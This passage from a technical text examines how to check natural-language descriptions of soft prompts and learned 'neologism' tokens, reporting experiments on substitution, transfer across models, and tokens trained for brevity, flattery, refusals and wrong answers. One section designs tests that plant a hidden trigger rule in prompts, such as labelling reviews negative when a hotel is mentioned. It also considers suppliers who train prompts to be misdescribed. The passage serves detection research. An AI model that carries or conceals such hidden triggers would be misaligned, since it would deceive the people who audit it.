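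### Inputs from outside the task

A description can account for a soft prompt's effect on film reviews but omit its effects on other inputs. To look for those effects, the tester runs the model on other tasks, ordinary requests, longer texts and other languages, each time with the soft prompt, with the description in its place, and with neither.

Suppose the soft prompt noticeably changes the answers to 60 of 200 requests, and the description changes 45, including 40 that the soft prompt changes in the same way. The description then accounts for two-thirds of the soft prompt's side effects and adds five of its own. The 20 unexplained cases are worth reading because they may share something that a better description would include.

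Even changing the wording around a prompt can change its effect. One of the arithmetic prompts in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* multiplied two-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time in the format used for training. When the researchers put the same vectors into differently worded questions, the model answered 4949 or 4989 for 53 × 93 instead of 4929. "Multiply the numbers" is a good description of what the prompt does in the training format, but it overstates what the prompt does in differently worded questions.

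Random inputs are a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a prompt makes the model misbehave on one input in 1,000, a test of 500 random inputs will miss it about 61% of the time, and a tester needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who suspects a particular problem, such as bias against a group of job applicants, will do better by writing inputs aimed at it.

### The same score for different reasons

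A soft prompt and its description can also be equally accurate on the training task but give different answers. Suppose both are right on 90% of two-class examples. If their errors are unrelated, their answers match only 82% of the time. If the description captures how the soft prompt makes the model classify examples, the two should also tend to produce the same errors. Some examples are hard with any prompt, so the tester should check whether the description reproduces more of the soft prompt's errors than the true instruction does.

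A correct list of labels is especially weak evidence here, because a prompt that relies on a shortcut has the same labels as one that doesn't. A robot-control experiment in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* illustrates a similar problem. The model opened a drawer in 30.0% of trials without a soft prompt, 21.7% with a fully trained one, and 45.0% with one whose training was stopped early. "Open the drawer" describes both prompts equally well, although the fully trained one seems to have made the robot worse at the task. With only 60 trials per condition, the exact figures are uncertain.

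Claims about how a soft prompt affects the model's decisions need a separate test that uses the soft prompt itself. If a description implies that the prompt makes the model treat "outside" as a sign that one sentence follows from another, the tester can add "outside" to sentence pairs in ways that don't change the right answer. With the soft prompt in place, the model's answers should shift towards the entailment label, and adding other words of similar frequency should have less effect. Ramati and colleagues propose going further in future work by editing the description, turning the edited text back into a continuous prompt and measuring how performance changes.

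### Trying the description on another model

An accurate description in ordinary language should be of some use to any capable model, so a tester can try it on a second one. If it works only on the model that produced it, its effect may depend on a quirk of that model. The original vectors often won't fit the second model, so the description's score there needs a new ceiling to be compared against. This can be the score of the true instruction, if it is known, or of a new soft prompt trained on the second model.

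Transfer is a weaker test than it seems, because a description can work on a second model without making sense to people. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B for synonyms of a new word that made its answers one sentence long, and one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" passes the substitution test fairly well, but no person would take it to mean "brief", so in the terms of *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* it is fairly faithful but not scrutable. Both models come from Google and may share training data, so a model from another company would have been a stricter test.

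Failure to transfer is just as hard to interpret, because ordinary text prompts can fail too. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts with worked examples down to the minimum that still worked on one model, then tried each shortened prompt on five others and scored how well the output met the required constraints. Prompts shortened for gemma-2-9b-it worked on all five, with an average score of 96.7%, and those for Mistral-Small-24B averaged 88.8%. The prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on every other model. These prompts were text from the start, so the failures can't be due to a wrong description of a soft prompt. Transfer also got worse when the prompts for two of the models were shortened further, which suggests testing a fuller wording of a terse description before rejecting it.

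When the vectors do fit a second model, researchers can also compare the prompt's effects on the two models. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the researchers moved the object-finding prompts to Qwen3.5-9B. The prompts helped on 13 datasets by an average of 2.9 points and hurt on seven by an average of 3.1, so the overall gain was small. They helped most on sports images and hurt most on industrial ones.

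These vectors beat their written descriptions on 18 datasets, 12 of them by clearly more than one point. The researchers count differences of up to one point as ties. On the lacrosse images, the vectors scored 17.1 and the description 7.1. The researchers used the better of two descriptions for each dataset, so the descriptions must have left out something in the vectors that the newer model could still use.

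### Planting a second behaviour

All of these tests can miss an omission that nobody thought to look for. The most direct way to measure how often a description method omits something is to train prompts with a known extra behaviour and see whether the descriptions mention it. For instance, the tester could train ten prompts to classify film reviews normally and another ten to do the same but answer "negative" whenever a review mentions a hotel. Before describing the prompts, the tester has to confirm that the second group learned the hotel rule. Whoever judges the descriptions shouldn't know which prompts have it.

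Suppose the descriptions mention hotels for seven of the ten altered prompts and one of the ten normal ones, a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The descriptions then mention nothing unusual for 30% of altered prompts and 90% of normal ones, so getting such a description divides the odds of a hidden rule by three. If the tester started out thinking there was a 10% chance of a hidden rule, that chance falls to about 3.6%, which is only limited reassurance about a file from a stranger.

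Ten prompts are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the descriptions identified all ten planted rules, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. The tester would need to vary the rule as well, because a method that detects a rule about hotels may miss a rule about dates, or one that applies to only one training example in 500.

Nobody seems to have published this test for soft prompts. The nearest result is the SNLI experiment by Ramati and colleagues, but the describing model's training data may have included discussions of the dataset's flaws. Planting a rule that doesn't appear in the training data would remove that doubt. The test still wouldn't cover a supplier who deliberately trains a prompt to be described falsely, unless the tester trains some of the planted prompts to hide their rule in the same way.

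| Test | Result | What the tester may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | High recovery | The words produce much of the measured effect, perhaps for a different reason |
| Substitution | Low recovery | The words can't replace the prompt; they may still be true if accurate instructions also recover little |
| Untrained, other-task or no prompt | Similar description | The description is not evidence about this prompt |
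| Several seeds | The same statement recurs | It is probably not an accident of one run, if the controls lack it |
| Inputs outside the task | Soft prompt and description differ | The description leaves something out or adds something |
| Second model | Description works | Its effect doesn't depend on one model, but people may still misread it |
| Second model | Description fails | Little, until a fuller wording and a true instruction have had the same trial |
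| Planted behaviour | Descriptions usually mention it | The method can find rules of that kind |
| Planted behaviour | Descriptions usually omit it | Silence about such rules is no reassurance |

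## What this means for new words added to a model's vocabulary

Researchers can add a trained vector to a model's vocabulary as a new word, or neologism token, and use it in ordinary sentences. Training changes only the new token's embedding, so the token is much like a single-vector soft prompt, and interpreting it raises many of the same problems. But unlike a soft prompt, which normally stands in front of the text where nobody can refer to it, the new word has a grammatical role and a name, so people can negate it, combine it with other words and ask the model to define it.

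### One new word in a frozen model

New words with learned embeddings appeared first in image models. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced textual inversion, which teaches a text-to-image model a new word from three to five pictures of an object or style. They started the word's embedding from a rough description such as "cat" or "sculpture" and trained it in phrases such as "A photo of ___" until the frozen model could recreate the pictures. The word then worked in new phrases, such as "an oil painting of ___". It also reproduced details, such as the colour pattern of a teapot, that were missing from images made from people's descriptions of up to 30 words.

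In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and language models divide the world into different concepts, and that new words would let people teach a model human concepts and refer to the model's own. Unlike an ordinary soft prompt, which affects every input it is attached to, a new word acts only where the user writes it, and the model otherwise behaves exactly as before.

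Hewitt and colleagues then tested the idea on Gemma 3 4B. Their method has four steps:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary and start it from the embedding of an unrelated word, either "accurate" or "single".
2. Take a question and add "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the blank.
3. Pair the question with a chosen answer that shows the target behaviour and a rejected answer that shows the model's normal behaviour.
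4. Adjust the new embedding to make the chosen answer more probable, and leave everything else fixed.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another model and wrote out the loss. Let *c* be the change in the chosen answer's log-probability compared with the original model, and *r* the change in the rejected answer's. The loss is

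−log σ(β(*c* − *r*)) − log σ(β*c*),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.2, controls the scale. The first term rewards a wider gap between the two answers. Training could widen the gap by making both answers less probable, and the second term discourages this.

### What the new words did

Hewitt and colleagues trained tokens for seven behaviours, using 700 questions with three answers each, and tested them on 100 other questions. They also asked Gemma for synonyms of each token and asked it 12 open questions about the token's meaning. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers to the open questions into a single instruction. The researchers then replaced the token with each synonym or instruction.

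In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the level in the training answers. A score is above 100% if the behaviour is stronger than in those answers.

| Target behaviour | New token | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
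| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The averages make the descriptions look slightly better than they are, because scores above 100% on some behaviours offset low scores on others. With scores capped at 100%, the averages would be 90%, 78% and 39%. The choice of loss also affected the results. Tokens trained only to make the chosen answers more probable averaged 70%, and the "like" token reached only 30%.

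Park and colleagues trained two tokens on Mistral 7B, both starting from the word "general". One cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, closing 95.5% of the gap to the training answers. The other made answers suitable for young children and closed 69.2% of the gap. The written instructions used to produce the training answers closed 94.8% and 85.7%, respectively. So a new word has no clear advantage when people can already say what they want. It would have to be useful for behaviours that are hard to put into words, where a description is also hardest to check.

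### What carries over from soft prompts

As with soft prompts, quite different vectors can fit the same behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues trained five of their tokens in three ways: with the original sentence only, with several wordings that included negations, and with several wordings plus a penalty on the embedding's length. The table gives the average scores.

| Use of the token | One sentence | Several wordings | Several, with penalty |
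|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| One token, various wordings | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| One token, negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two tokens together | 52% | 76% | 54% |

All three versions work in the original sentence, but they behave quite differently when two tokens appear together. Success in the training sentence therefore leaves a good deal open about how a token will act elsewhere. (The versions with several wordings also trained for about ten times as many steps, so the wordings may not explain the whole difference.)

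The starting word can also affect how people interpret a token. In the soft prompts that Zhang and colleagues trained, the word nearest to a vector was usually the one it had started from. With neologism tokens, the starting word shows up in the model's answers. The "like" token started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The token for wrong answers also started from "single", and its synonyms were "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro". The token for single-sentence answers started from "accurate", and Gemma introduced one example as an "accurate" answer, "as you requested", although the request didn't contain that word.

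Leftover words can do fairly well in the substitution test. Before any training, asking Gemma for "an accurate answer" cuts the average length from 787 words to 597, which closes 27% of the gap for short answers. "Exact" and "precise", two of the synonyms for the short-answer token, closed 36% and 48%, so more than half of each score could come from an effect the starting word already had. For the "like" token, the best synonym was "single" itself. A fair test would subtract the starting word's score from each synonym's score.

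This doesn't always happen. Park and colleagues got "brief" and "succinct" for their short-answer token, and "childlike" and "simple" for the other, with nothing related to "general". Training each token from several starting words would show which synonyms come from the starting word.

The third problem is the length of the learned embedding vectors, and the clearest measurements come from textual inversion. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* that learned tokens often had a length above 20, while ordinary tokens averaged about 0.4. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly reports a learned token more than 50 times as long as the average word for an attribute such as "blue" or "ceramic".

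Kim and colleagues explain why a long embedding is a problem in many transformers. Each block rescales its input *x* to a standard length, computes an update *F* from the result and adds the update to the original vector:

*y* = *x* + *F*(norm(*x*)).

Because of the rescaling, the update doesn't grow with *x*. An update of length 1 at right angles to *x* turns *x* by 68 degrees if *x* has length 0.4, but by only 3 degrees if it has length 20. When *x* is long, the other words in the sentence can therefore hardly affect how the model represents the token. A request for a painting of a particular dog in a Santa hat may produce the dog without the hat. The measured difference in angle was smaller than in this example. Each block turned textual-inversion tokens by an average of 21 degrees, and tokens that the researchers kept at normal length by an average of 34 degrees.

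Shortening the embedding after training helps only partly. When Kim and colleagues did this, the score for following the prompt rose from 0.292 to 0.466, but the score for resembling the object fell from 0.561 to 0.243, because the token had relied partly on its length. Fixing the length from the start and training only the direction worked better, scoring 0.522 for following the prompt and 0.450 for resembling the object.

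Hewitt and colleagues saw unusually long embeddings in Gemma too. They added a penalty of 0.1 × max(length − 1, 0) to the loss, so an embedding of length 3 adds 0.2. The penalty helped in most uses but lowered the score for two tokens used together from 76% to 54%.

A very long vector is far from every token by Euclidean distance, so cosine similarity is the better measure for finding the nearest words. It works better even for real words. Kim and colleagues found that the nearest tokens to "apple" by cosine included "apples", "fruit" and "pear", while the nearest by Euclidean distance included "altrin" and "heartnews".

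### What a place in a sentence adds

A neologism token has a name, so a user can ask "What are some synonyms for ___?" as with any other word. The question may work because of the token's place in the training sentence, as *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* suggests. The answers are still unreliable. Mistral described one of its tokens with words that don't exist, "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, Park and colleagues allowed the model to write its new tokens, and they think the invented words may be failed attempts to write the token itself.

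New words can also be negated. The tokens that Hewitt and colleagues trained in one sentence scored 76% when negated, even though their training included no negations. Park and colleagues asked Mistral to explain language processing using the child-friendly token alone, then with "not" before it, then with "anti-" before it, and the answers became steadily more technical. They take this to suggest that the token marks a position on a scale. But this is one example, and the answer with "not" may just be Mistral's normal answer.

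Sastre and Rosá (2026) tested negation more thoroughly in *Concept Tokens*, using tokens trained on definitions instead of examples of behaviour. They trained a token for "hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, on 20 paragraphs about the term in which the token replaced the word. They then told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model either to generate [token] or not to, and asked it 1,000 factual questions.

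| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not generate ___ | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |
| None | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
| Generate ___ | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% |
| Do not generate hallucinations | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% |

Negating the token reduced hallucinations, mostly because the model declined to answer more often, and correct answers also fell. The negated token had much the same effect as the ordinary word. Asserting the token raised hallucinations by only 2.5 points, which could be chance. It also made the model decline more often, which the meaning of "hallucinations" would not predict.

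Combining new words is harder than using one at a time. When Park and colleagues used both of their tokens in one request, scores fell from 95.5% to 84.5% for short answers and from 69.2% to 23.4% for child-friendly answers.

### Four things people call a token's meaning

The "meaning" of a learned token may refer to the label a person gave it, the words near it, the model's description of it, or the behaviour it causes. These can disagree, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

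The label is only for people, because the model receives only the vector. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues recommend unfamiliar labels to guard against confirmation bias. Their example of a familiar label is the "sentiment neuron" OpenAI found in a network. The name suggests a human concept, but the neuron probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

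The same caution applies to a token that Hewitt and colleagues trained for "likely" answers, those to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. They trained it jointly with tokens for short answers and for answers with more numbers. With the "likely" token, 67% of Gemma's answers met the criterion, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But the "short" token produced "likely" answers 72% of the time, and 63% of the answers to the "likely" token were short. Someone who saw only the "likely" token's answers might reasonably have labelled it "short". The two tokens aren't interchangeable, though, since adding "likely" to a request for numbers raised the share of "likely" answers from 10% to 24%, while only 4% of the answers were short.

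A token can also have a different effect from the word it replaced in training. Sastre and Rosá trained a token on definitions of "recasting", a teaching method in which the teacher repeats a learner's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. When pupils' answers contained errors, the token made Llama recast 62% of them. With the word "recasting" in the same instruction, Llama recast only 17% and explicitly corrected the pupil in 78% of cases. The label "recasting" therefore describes the token's effect better than the word's, though imperfectly, because with the token Llama also "corrected" 54% of answers that had no mistakes.

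There is strong evidence that the "like" token produces the behaviour. It raised the share of "like" among all words from 0.3% to 9.3%, compared with 9.0% in the training answers. The description raised it to 3.1%. Much of that description is about a solitary tone and "individual elements", probably because the token's starting word was "single". It also includes an instruction to use fillers such as "like", but Gemma's answers to the 12 questions were full of "like", and Gemini was given those answers when it wrote the summary. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up the behaviour from the style of Gemma's answers rather than from their description of the token. If so, even the 32% overstates how well Gemma described the behaviour.

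The same could be true of the flattery token, whose description scored 100%. Asked what flattery-token responses were like, Gemma called them robotic and overly formal in one answer, and clever and playful in two others. While answering, it also told the user how brilliant and insightful they were, and the summary recommends opening with a compliment. Giving Gemini a dozen ordinary answers written with the token, and no questions about the token's meaning, would show how much the questions contributed.

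For wrong answers, the description produced answers that were more wrong than the training answers. Gemini rated wrongness from 1 to 10 and gave the training answers 7.6, the token's answers 7.8 and the description's answers 9.3. The description calls for random words or strings of characters, answers that are cut short, and misspellings. The training answers came from a model instructed to be factually wrong or fatally flawed, so they were probably more like ordinary answers with false content. A random string is wrong, but producing one is different from confidently giving a false date. The 127% therefore shows that the description causes bad answers, but not that it is accurate.

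The "lack" case shows most clearly that a word's effect on a model can differ from its meaning. In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of their single-sentence token. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", made up a pronunciation and listed matching synonyms, including "no", "lack", "absence" and "void". Although Gemma had invented the definition, asking for "a lack answer" shortened the answers of both Gemma and Gemini. Gemma's average fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed about 65% of the gap to the training answers. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have a similar effect on models but look unrelated to people.

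"Lack" may be less special than it seems. In later tests with the same sentence, "text" cut Gemma's average to 17.7 sentences and "assertion" cut it to 13.1, although neither word means "brief". "Record" left it at 42.8, so not every word in that sentence shortens answers. Testing a few dozen randomly chosen words would show how unusual the drop to 15.8 with "lack" is. The drop may also have an ordinary explanation, since "a lack answer" could suggest one that leaves things out. Gemma's tiramisu recipe, which listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and then said "Repeat", fits that explanation.

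| Token | Human label | Synonyms | Long description | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use "like" | Fits the behaviour | Little support; they echo the starting word | Partly supported, perhaps only through Gemma's style | Well supported |
| Wrong answers | Fits the behaviour | Weak support; "tiny" closed 24% | Causes wrong answers, probably of a different kind | Well supported |
| Single sentence | Fits the behaviour | "Statement" closed 86%; "lack" worked despite a false definition | Well supported, with an error | Well supported |

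The single-sentence description wrongly allows "an exact quote" as an answer. Exact quotes were not part of the training, and the idea may come from the word "accurate". The description still scored 98% because the test counted sentences, which can't reveal this mistake.

None of these conclusions relies on the nearest words in the embedding matrix. A token's starting word and the length of its vector can change which words a lookup returns, so anyone naming a token should treat its neighbours as a hint at most and choose the label from the behaviour the token produces.

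### Whether use gives a token a meaning

Hewitt and colleagues base their method on the distributional hypothesis, which they trace to the linguist J. R. Firth. It holds that a word's contexts define its meaning. On this view, a token that appears in the right sentences with the right answers has a meaning in the same sense as any other word. The tokens' transfer to new wordings and to negation supports this view, as do synonyms such as "succinct", which have no obvious connection to the starting word.

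Sastre and Rosá's experiment with two towers suggests that contexts work best when they describe something the model has already learned about. They trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the "Austral Tower", a fictional landmark in Montevideo. With the first token, the model answered factual questions correctly, told jokes and made analogies. With the second, it wrote about a famous tower in Uruguay but made up names, dates and heights, and its predictions for the location were split between Montevideo and Buenos Aires. Even the general theme may have come partly from the name, because the training text put "(Austral Tower)" after every occurrence of the token.

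On the more sceptical view, these experiments have shown only an effect on behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues used their trained tokens almost entirely in requests for a certain kind of answer. People also use words to make statements, such as "That answer was flattering", and to judge whether other people's statements are true. A vector that makes a model flatter the user could work well in requests but be useless for either of these purposes. The position paper accepts that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness. It counts a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as a request the model then follows, and a token can meet that standard through its effect on behaviour alone.

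A recognition test could help decide between the two views. The tester would show the model answers written by other people, some flattering and some not, and ask which are "___ answers", with the flattery token in the blank. If the model picks out the flattering ones, training on requests has given the token a use beyond the behaviour it was trained to cause. If the model does no better than it would with the starting word in the blank, the token is closer to a control setting that can fit into a sentence.
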